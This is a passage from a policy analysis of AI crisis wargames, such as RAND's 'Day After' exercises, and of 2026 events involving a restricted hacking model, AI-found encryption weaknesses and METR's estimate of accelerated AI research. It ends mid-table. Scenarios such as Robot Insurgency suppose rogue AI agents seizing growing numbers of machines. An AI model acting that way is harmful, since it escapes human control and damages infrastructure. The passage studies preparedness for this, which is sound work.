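The "Day After" exercises are loose tests in the sense used earlier. They combine fast events with unfamiliar technology, criminals or rival states, and no series compares a fast version of a crisis with a slow one. One way to separate the causes is to imagine the same crisis unfolding over two years and ask which problems would remain. The answers in the last column come from this thought experiment, so they are judgements, not results of the exercises.

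| Weakness | Where it appeared | If the crisis took two years |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed threshold for a national crisis | Europe | A few weeks of debate would do little harm |
| International talks are too slow | Europe, Robot Insurgency | Some talks could finish in time |
| Normal government procedures are too slow | Two Moonshots | Most could run their course |
| Job losses overwhelm the safety net | Economic games | Governments could expand some programmes |
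| Nobody in government can assess the AI independently | Europe, Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency | Remains until the government finds experts |
| The developer decides what officials learn | Europe | Remains without a legal duty or contract |
| No survey of vulnerable systems | Europe, Robot Insurgency | Remains until somebody carries one out |
| No means of shutting down selected machines | Robot Insurgency | Remains until manufacturers build it in |
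| The government has a stake in the developer | Europe | Remains |
| Nobody can recall an open-weight model | Europe | Remains |

In the first four rows, institutions mainly failed by responding too slowly. A week's delay can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast the crisis grows. If AI agents double the number of machines they control every day, a government that waits a week to find out who sent them will face 128 times as many compromised machines (2^7). If the number doubles every month, it will face only about 18 per cent more.

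The broadest warning about speed comes from the economic games. In nearly all 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, players expected that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and that the safety net might not cope. Shenk, Girven and colleagues mainly conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. The games are mostly evidence of what informed people fear, because a discussion can't measure how quickly an unemployment office processes claims. But the concern is consistent with RAND's review of forecasting, which found that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up.

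The other six weaknesses would exist even if AI developed slowly. A government with nobody who can evaluate a model depends on the developer even if it has a year to decide instead of a week. A minister who has publicly championed a company may find it just as embarrassing to turn against it in a slow crisis, and perhaps easier to delay doing so. These findings don't prove that fast AI development makes institutions fail, because the institutions in these exercises lacked basic capabilities from the start.

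Speed still makes such gaps more dangerous because it leaves less time to fill them. A government that starts recruiting technical experts when a crisis begins can finish within two years, but not within a week. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that even the shortest security clearance takes six months, while only one week passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency.

In Two Moonshots, part of the time pressure came from the participants' own beliefs. The scenario gave everyone the same Chinese deadline of 12 months, but participants who expected AGI to bring a lasting advantage saw more need for haste. Some popular remedies would also have been too slow for that deadline. Participants often recommended more capital and looser energy regulation to speed up American AI, but a new power plant can take years to build even with a permit. Access to government data, which they also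 proposed, could help sooner.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure. If participants cope much better, the lack of those capabilities was probably an important cause of their difficulties. RAND could test the effect of speed similarly by keeping today's capabilities and letting three months pass between turns instead of one week. It would need several groups for each version, because a group with eleven officials may respond differently from one with eleven analysts, whatever the speed.

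## How far can the findings be trusted?

No published exercise appears to have run the same crisis on a slow and a fast timeline and compared the results. As far as the record shows, nobody has measured how a shorter timeline alone affects an institution's decisions.

The closest evidence from human players comes from Two Moonshots, RAND's exercise about a race to AGI. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice varied with how much time they thought they had. But those beliefs weren't randomly assigned. Participants who thought they had little time may also have been the most worried about China, and that worry could explain their advice equally well.

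Two mathematical models, neither with human players, compare takeoff speeds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI companies that race for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months in the main version and 36 months in a check. If the companies coordinate in the slower version, they cut research to almost nothing and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4 per cent, much as in the faster one. But the modellers assumed a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed in both versions, so although the check shows that the conclusions don't depend on the 18-month figure, it can't show whether a faster takeoff is more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how to verify restraint in AI development, also uses the figures of 18 months and 75 per cent, describes them as illustrative, and repeats its main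 results with a 36-month takeoff.

### An experiment with two clocks

Organisers can use a game to isolate a cause by running it many times in two versions that differ in one respect and assigning players to a version at random, as Goldblum and Reddie (2023) describe in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*. They and their colleagues did this with SIGNAL, a game about nuclear weapons, by changing the weapons on the players' cards. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

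For a schedule stress test, the organisers would change the clock. With the one-week and three-month versions of Robot Insurgency suggested earlier, the experiment would go like this:

1. The organisers recruit players, sort them into officials and analysts, and draw lots within each group to decide who gets which clock.
2. Before the first game, they publish the outcome they will measure and how they will score it.
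3. The same facilitators run both versions from the same written instructions, with two hours of discussion in each.
4. Two people who had no part in designing the game read the transcripts, with the dates removed, and score them separately.

The random draw matters because the groups differ so much. If the run with one official had been on the fast clock and the run with eleven on the slow one, nobody could have separated the effect of speed from that of experience. Keeping the discussion at two hours matters too, because otherwise the effect of a faster crisis would be mixed with that of a shorter meeting.

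Choosing which outcome to record is harder. If the rules say that a security clearance takes six months, no group on the fast clock will finish one, but that can be worked out from the schedule without running the experiment. The experiment is worth running only for outcomes that depend on what the players decide. A good outcome would be whether the group agrees on a measure, names an official with the legal power to carry it out, and finds a source of information other than the developer.

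Such an experiment can be simple. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's game about cyberattacks, in which more than 250 players each received one of four briefing packets. The packets differed in whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the players could respond with one. A researcher could likewise vary the speed of a crisis by printing different dates in the packets.

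### How many games it would take

RAND's largest published set consists of 26 games about the economy and society. Suppose RAND had put 13 of them on each clock and recorded whether each group reached a usable decision. Let a and b be the true success rates on the fast and slow clocks, and m the average of the two. The number of games needed on each clock is about:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

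The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If 24 per cent of groups succeed on the fast clock and 76 per cent on the slow one, n is (1.39 + 0.51)² / 0.52², or about 13. So 26 games would reliably detect only a difference of about 50 percentage points or more, and smaller effects need far more games. The last column assumes that RAND devotes all its exercises to the experiment and continues to run 52 a year, the rate Girven reported.

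| Success on fast and slow clocks | Difference | Games needed in total | Time at RAND's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% and 76% | 52 points | About 26 | 6 months |
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | About 47 | 11 months |
| 35% and 65% | 30 points | About 85 | 20 months |
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | About 194 | 3.7 years |
| 45% and 55% | 10 points | About 783 | 15 years |

A 20-point difference in success rates would matter a great deal to a government, but a study of 26 games would detect it only about one time in six. Even then, the study would overstate the difference, because with 13 games on each clock and success rates near one half, an observed difference must be at least 38 points, nearly twice the true one, to be statistically significant.

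Counting players instead of games wouldn't solve the problem, because people in the same room influence each other. Scoring each decision on a scale would help somewhat, but with 26 games the organisers could still detect only large differences, of a little over one standard deviation or more. If they asked 250 people to decide alone, they could detect a difference of about 18 points, but they would lose the arguments between ministries that make a game worth running. Offering players fewer choices would also help, because more options generally require a larger sample, as Reddie and colleagues note.

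### The designers' assumptions and the guest list

Repeating a game many times can't correct an error in its design. Players of SIGNAL treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though neither was labelled. Reddie and colleagues also warn that players may caricature real countries based on what they already believe about them. Most of the AI games have a team or an opponent called China, so some of China's behaviour in them may come from the players' stereotypes. Using invented countries avoids this, but makes it less clear how the results apply to real ones.

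The usual defence is that every method simplifies. Reddie and colleagues describe a "trilemma": designers must trade off realism, player engagement and usefulness for analysis. A game with every detail of government would be unplayable, and nobody could tell which detail mattered. This is a fair defence of simple games if outsiders can check the simplifications. The SIGNAL team published its manual and an account of its design decisions so that others could repeat the study or change the game.

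The choice of players raises a similar problem. RAND selects participants for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and people who accept an invitation to an AI crisis exercise are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. It isn't clear how much this matters. Reddie's lecture slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" players among the field's open questions.

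Smith and colleagues wanted a broad range of participants because AGI could affect so many areas that no single profession would think of everything. That is sensible for compiling a list of gaps. If one official knows that the government has no register of connected robots, that gap belongs on the list whether or not the other fifteen agree. But choosing participants this way gives weaker support for claims about what most of them wanted, because a different group might have produced a different majority.

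### The referee's influence

In games where players' actions can succeed or fail, a referee decides which do. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the referee is the dominant player because everyone else has to accept the referee's version of events.

To measure how much such decisions vary, Epstein had AI models rejudge 378 actions from nine games about an AI incident, keeping the original rolls of a 20-sided die. For example, a player gave an action a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the player needed 9 and had a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. A model free to set its own target chose 12 with no bonus, so the action failed.

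When the models could set any target, repeating the judgement changed 14 to 16 per cent of action outcomes, or about six of the 42 in each game. When they started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it, only 3 to 6 per cent changed, or one to three per game.

An organiser who checks only the overall success rate could easily overlook these changes, because they mostly cancel out. One free judge reversed 47 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes but raised the number of successes by only nine. Yet one of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time a model judged the actions again.

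The judges were AI models and the players followed a script, so human facilitators could be more or less consistent than the AI judges. Epstein also judged each action separately. In a live game, one changed ruling can alter every later move, so its effect on the final result could be larger.

The criticism about referee bias applies most directly to Intelligence Rising, in which facilitators combine dice with their own judgement. It applies less to RAND's exercises, because RAND writes the second turn in advance and nobody rules on whether the first turn's advice worked. RAND's notetakers still have to interpret what participants meant. Wargamers reduce referee bias by methods such as starting from fixed odds, recording the reason for each ruling, rotating referees and using a panel. None of these is expensive, and starting from fixed odds would probably help most.

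### Vivid stories

People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily imagine how it would happen. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the simulation heuristic. In a related experiment in 1982, they asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Those asked about both a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked only about a break. This is a mistake, because a break together with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one.

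A crisis exercise may leave officials more worried about rogue robots than the evidence justifies. They spend two hours on a detailed chain of events, and each detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. *AI 2027* could affect its readers in the same way.

Girven says RAND's goal "is not prediction but preparedness". A game can show that a gap in preparedness exists without showing how likely the crisis is. Sarma and colleagues also warn against planning only for comfortable futures, and a vivid story is a good way to correct that.

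The likelihood of the crisis still matters when a finance minister has to choose which gap to fill first. Organisers could ask participants to estimate it before and after the game. If the estimates rose although the participants had learned nothing new about the real world, the story probably influenced them. Governments should in any case get their probabilities from people who haven't just played the game.

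### Organisers who report on their own games

The people who design AI exercises usually also run them, take notes and write the reports. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, describe wargaming communities as "guild-like" and think this has often kept out social science methods. Goldblum and Reddie worry about a worse case, in which referees steer a game towards the result a sponsor wants, for example to justify a new weapons programme.

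There is no sign of that in the AI exercises, but outsiders can't check much. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, and the published reports on its "Day After" exercises cover 46 American runs and three European ones, at most about a quarter of the total. The others may have been rehearsals or training sessions, or RAND may still be writing them up. Outsiders can't tell whether those runs went differently.

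RAND discloses that donors to the centre that ran Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. It says that donors have no influence on its findings and that its reports undergo peer review. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across runs once they have enough, which would make the evidence more systematic.

Organisers also know things about a game that an outsider would miss, and some will criticise their own work. Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which ran the exercise he tested, yet he reported that one of the exercise's findings was fragile. He could do so because the project had logged every ruling and the reasons for it. Other organisers could publish similar records, with participants' names removed, and list all their runs, including those without a report.

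Much of the disagreement over whether wargames are valid is about what they are for. Goldblum and Reddie distinguish games that explore a problem from games that test an answer, and complain that people confuse the two. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) value wargames partly because they let researchers study events that are rare or hard to observe. RAND's exercises are good exploration, but it would be a mistake to cite them as proof that governments fail because AI develops quickly.

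### Does everything else stand still?

Another objection is that the exercises speed up AI but leave the rest of the world as it is today. This objection combines three arguments, and each would lead to a different change in test design.

One reason to doubt the findings is that society may adopt AI slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which society changes will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations adapt. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, a test that assumes AI will transform the economy as soon as it is capable of doing so will exaggerate the strain on institutions.

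How much this matters depends on the institution. Suppose the AI in the earlier accountant example eventually replaces 80,000 people. If employers take eight years to adopt it, job centres will see 10,000 of them a year and may well cope. A stress test of job centres should therefore include both long and short delays before wide use. Slow adoption helps much less against hackers, because a few early users can do a lot of damage. It doesn't help a regulator of AI companies, which has to keep up with progress inside the laboratories.

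Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, many people point out that clinical trials would still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, but they don't ask, as Kapoor and colleagues do, whether trials could become faster. A schedule stress test also treats institutions as fixed, but it does so to find out what needs to change. Designers could go further by having participants choose one obstacle to remove and estimate how long removing it would take.

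The second argument is that governments move faster in emergencies. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it in March 2020. Not every stage can speed up that much. Suppose an emergency cut the hypothetical inspection law's time in parliament from eight months to one, and the work on its technical standard from six months to three, but hiring and training inspectors still took six. The lead time would fall from twenty months to ten. If AI that can break into networks arrived in twelve months, the law would be two months early instead of eight months late. But if ministers recognised the emergency only six months before the AI arrived, the law would still be four months late.

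A designer should therefore state how far each stage can speed up and what would have to happen first, then calculate the margin with and without the emergency. In a game, the rules could let players rush a law through with some drawback, such as a higher risk that it contains mistakes. Otherwise players would have no reason to choose the normal procedure.

The third argument is that governments can use AI themselves. METR (2026) tried this itself in a two-hour game. Three of its researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, but pretended to have AI that could complete tasks of about 200 hours. Everyone else in the game had only the AI of February 2026, which could complete tasks of about 12 hours. METR wanted to find out how the researchers would work, what would still delay them, and how much faster they would be.

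A regulator could copy the format with its inspectors to find out which steps AI can't shorten, such as a legal deadline for consultation. The players' estimates of their own speed deserve more caution. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since that trial in 2025, but people may still misjudge their effect. METR's game also gave the better AI only to its own staff. A government might instead get the best systems late, as Britain does in the Take-Off scenario, months after the Americans, so a good test would vary that delay.

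### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the events it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a prediction of rapid progress attracts money and talent to AI and makes regulation seem more urgent. They compare this to Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

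A stress test can make its own prediction come true in the same way. If a real government followed the advice of the Two Moonshots participants who wanted to speed up American AI, AI would probably arrive sooner, leaving less time for every other policy.

The result can also prevent the failure it describes. If a test shows that the inspection law will be eight months late, parliament may tell the regulator to start hiring early, and the law may be ready in time. Critics could then call the test a false alarm, even though it served its purpose. To avoid this, the analyst should write the finding as a condition: if the model arrives in twelve months and nobody changes the schedule, the inspectors will be eight months late. Anyone can later check whether the schedule changed.

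Shared expectations also make agreement between sources weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social networks, so even separate organisations may make the same mistakes.

### What each method can establish

| Method | Can establish | Can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-time calculation | Whether a measure would be late for an assumed date | Whether the date is right |
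| Reading the rules | Whether the documents give someone the power and a procedure to decide | Whether staff follow them |
| Comparison across scenarios | Which assumptions make a policy fail | How likely those assumptions are |
| Written story | That a policy depends on something nobody has planned | That events would unfold that way |
| Game or crisis exercise without a comparison | That a gap exists, and how some informed people reason about it | How often officials would fail, or whether speed is the cause |
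| Two-clock experiment | Whether speed changes players' decisions | Whether real officials would decide the same way |

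## How did institutions respond when AI moved faster than expected in 2026?

In 2026, AI advanced faster than expected in hacking, cryptography and AI research. Each case gives some evidence of whether real officials behave like the players in an exercise. None has led to a disaster like those in RAND's scenarios.

### A hacking model arrives seven months early

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip recalls that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* still treated AI-enabled hacking as largely hypothetical. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use.

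In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached this level of skill around November 2026. If the trend line starts in February 2025, about 21 months of expected progress took 14 months, a compression factor of roughly 1.5. At that speed, the hypothetical inspection law, which also concerns models that can break into networks, has no margin left.

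The seven months apply mainly to exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding new ones. Recorded serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but the participants in Project Glasswing had also started spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend once its larger size is taken into account. Even if that explains the jump, regulators would have had no more time to respond.

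Governments tested Claude Mythos Preview and issued warnings. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model improved on earlier ones, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A minister would need to know this to decide how urgently to protect a power grid.

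Officials had little legal authority over the model's release. The European Commission couldn't enforce its rules for such models until August, and California's SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports, not permission to release. As far as the public could tell, Anthropic alone chose who got the model and when. The government may have been more involved than that. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he doesn't name.

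On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. On 22 June, a body representing the Five Eyes countries warned that the timeline for AI-powered cyberattacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The body told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident.

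Eleven weeks is quick for a joint statement by several governments, and much quicker than passing a law. But the warning came thirteen days after the general release, so a company that waited for it had already missed the nine weeks of restricted access. The organisations in Project Glasswing could use those weeks to repair their software, while most others had to wait for their suppliers' repairs.

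### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Engineers expected quantum computers to solve some of them eventually, so they had begun replacing the vulnerable methods with "post-quantum" ones. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the usual deadline for the switch was 2030, and that in March 2026 Google moved its recommended deadline to 2029.

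AI then found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had discovered them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the official post-quantum standards are unaffected. They haven't named the affected methods. VandeHei writes that the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

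Officials knew about the problem long before the public did. The dates of the pauses below come from *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News and based on two anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies begin to tell the NSA privately about unexpectedly fast progress |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes two findings that don't affect any system in use |
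| October | Anthropic reportedly pauses its cryptography research |
| November | Google's cryptography research reportedly comes to a standstill |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other agencies issue a public warning, and eight technology companies support it |
| 3 December | NIST, the agency in charge of civilian encryption standards, publishes a short statement |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the warning referred to their findings |
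| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause |

The public warning came between ten weeks and five months after the first private warnings, depending on when in the summer the talks began. VandeHei reports that the companies had expected it to come even later.

What the NSA asked for is less certain. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at its request. VandeHei also reports a request from the administration but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement mentions restricted access and stronger safeguards but no pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the agency's denial. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it, which suggests that officials had some say.

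The NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at important findings, according to Reuters, which could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Nobody has explained which law would apply. The US government often requires clearances for its own secret projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. In the past, the Commerce Department controlled the spread of cryptography.

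A private request can stop research within days, which no statute can. But it comes without public criteria, an end date or a way to appeal. The standard set at the beginning requires a response to be accountable as well as usable, so a fast response could still fail a stress test.

The merits of a pause depend on whether China would steal American results or reach them independently. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared theft, and pausing research leaves less to steal. But the cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks that telling American companies to stop won't work, and the companies warn in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in continuing, but estimates of China's progress lend their argument some support. One of Reuters'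 sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that security clearances would take six months or more, which is at least twice as long as that lead.

Public communication was confusing. In a joint statement, the NSA and its partner agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had to work that out for themselves. Soghoian criticises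 NIST for naming no algorithms and barely publicising its statement. Without that information, well-known engineers resorted to guessing.

Officials had good reason to say little, because naming the weak method would tell attackers where to look. Their advice was sensible even without the details, because an organisation that replaces all its older encryption is safer whichever method turns out to be weak. The same was true of the measures in Robot Insurgency that made sense whoever the attacker was. But following the advice is expensive, because organisations that don't know which method is weak can't tell what to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which do know, moved their own switch to newer encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

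The margin formula also has a flaw when applied to encryption, because attackers can copy data now and decrypt it later. Sabin reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Suppose a clinic sends a medical file in 2026 that has to stay private for ten years. The clinic switches to post-quantum encryption in 2027, and a practical attack on the old method arrives in 2030. By the formula, the clinic is three years early, but anyone who copied the file in 2026 can read it from 2030, six years before it stops being sensitive. Data like this needs post-quantum encryption before it is sent.

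### AI research at twice the earlier speed

The third surprise was the pace of AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

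METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this on a benchmark estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The gap is either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

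In a stress test at 1.4 times the planned speed, the hypothetical inspection law would be ready about six weeks before the model arrives, but at 1.9 times it would be four months late.

METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, though, so it is less informative about messier work.

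Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that something is missing, but governments still have to rely on a summary.

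In an earlier public risk report, from August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it called exceeding twofold "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to a doubling.

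Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

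If METR is right about July, and both meant the same threshold, recognition took almost four months. At twice the earlier pace, that much progress would previously have taken nearly eight months. METR (2026) had already judged in May that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. No government had a formal role in any of this. The New York law requiring regular summaries of such assessments doesn't take effect until January 2027.

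Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper.

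These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. AI could contribute a great deal to progress without raising the overall pace if other sources of improvement were contributing less, and the situation may have changed between October and late November. Anthropic and Google may also differ. Regulators have a problem because each company measures itself with its own index. A regulator would plan for a steady pace based on Google's report, but for twice that pace based on METR's.

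### Comparing the events with the exercises

| Weakness in the exercises | Mythos Preview | Encryption | Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials depend on developers for information | Partly, though Britain tested the model itself | Yes, the companies found and reported the weaknesses | Yes, Anthropic controlled what METR could publish |
| Nobody has agreed on a threshold for action | Yes, no public rule determined when to restrict or release the model | Yes, no public rule determined when research should stop | A threshold existed, but the company applied it to itself |
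| Coordination is slow | The Five Eyes warning followed the general release | The public warning came weeks or months after the private ones | Hardly tested, because no government had to decide |

Of the exercises' findings, the dependence on developers best matches the events of 2026. RAND's players identified it in 2025, so the finding doesn't rely on hindsight. The need for thresholds also matches. Anthropic had set one in advance, as the European participants in the FlowGPT exercise recommended, but an outside evaluator still thought it plausible that the company had crossed it months before saying so. The threshold was of limited use because Anthropic also decided when it applied.

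The exercises were less accurate about how developers behave. FlowGPT's developer had reason to play down the danger, whereas the real companies took bad news to the government themselves. In Intelligence Rising, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait for safety reasons, but Anthropic held back general access for nine weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the game's error, because its players were deciding about a far more powerful system at the end of a race. Still, an exercise that assumes every developer will hide problems and rush ahead could leave officials unprepared for developers that report problems or delay a release.

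In the encryption case, the information then stayed inside the government for months. The NSA knew of the weaknesses, but the people who run hospitals and banks did not. RAND's exercises can't easily reveal this kind of delay because they put all the senior officials in one room with the same briefing. Organisers could instead brief one player and measure how long the information takes to reach the others.

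RAND's scenarios also mostly begin with visible harm or a public announcement. In 2026, officials had to act on a danger seen only in test results, and they apparently did so through private requests to companies. No published exercise seems to have examined how long companies would comply with such requests, or what would happen if one refused.

### Why three cases can't prove the method

These three cases were chosen because AI advanced faster than expected and the response was open to criticism, so their resemblance to the exercises is unsurprising. A fair test would also include cases in which AI advanced faster than expected and institutions coped well, and cases in which institutions failed although AI was on schedule. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is closer to the second kind, since faster AI did not cause the standards bodies to fall behind. If institutions are often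 late anyway, their lateness in 2026 is weak evidence that faster AI delayed them.

All three cases also involve Anthropic, which announced the dangers of its own model and gave METR unusual access. Another developer might have done neither, leaving outsiders nothing to study. Even with this openness, the evidence is incomplete, because much of it comes from anonymous sources or is missing details that Anthropic removed. No attacker is known to have exploited the encryption weaknesses, so nobody can tell yet whether the response was adequate or whether luck prevented harm.

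The exercises' findings are also too vague to be proved wrong. "Coordination will be slow" fits almost anything a government does. A more specific prediction, such as "allied governments will take more than sixty days to issue a joint warning about a restricted model", could turn out to be false. The Five Eyes countries took 76 days after Mythos Preview, but that doesn't support a sixty-day threshold chosen afterwards. For a prediction to count as evidence, organisers would have to publish the number before the next model arrives and let somebody else check it.

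## Do institutions act on what the exercises find?

An exercise that finds a real gap changes nothing if nobody fills it. AI exercises are too recent to have much of a record, but governments have stress-tested banks and rehearsed for pandemics for years, with very different results.

### A bank test with a bill attached

In 2009 the Federal Reserve led a stress test of 19 companies that held about two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The test measured whether each company had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to keep lending through 2010 if the economy suffered a second shock of the same kind. Ten of the 19 did not.

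The Federal Reserve published its method in April and each bank's result on 7 May. The ten banks together needed $74.6 billion in capital. They had until 8 June to develop a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009), a car trade article. On 9 November, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten had met their targets, mainly by issuing new shares and converting existing preferred shares into common ones. The exception, the car-finance company GMAC, got its capital from the Treasury.

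Critics thought the recession assumed in the test was too mild. In the first year, the banks' overall losses were generally lower than the test implied, although credit card losses were slightly higher.

The Treasury had promised to supply the capital if private investors wouldn't. It never used the programme it set up for this (GMAC's money came from another rescue fund) and closed it that November. The promise still made bad results safer to publish. Some observers told GAO that publishing such results without government capital available to the banks could start a run on the weaker ones.

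### Pandemic exercises with little follow-up

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half of Britain's population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise's report concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes what happened next.

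| Date | Event |
|---|---|
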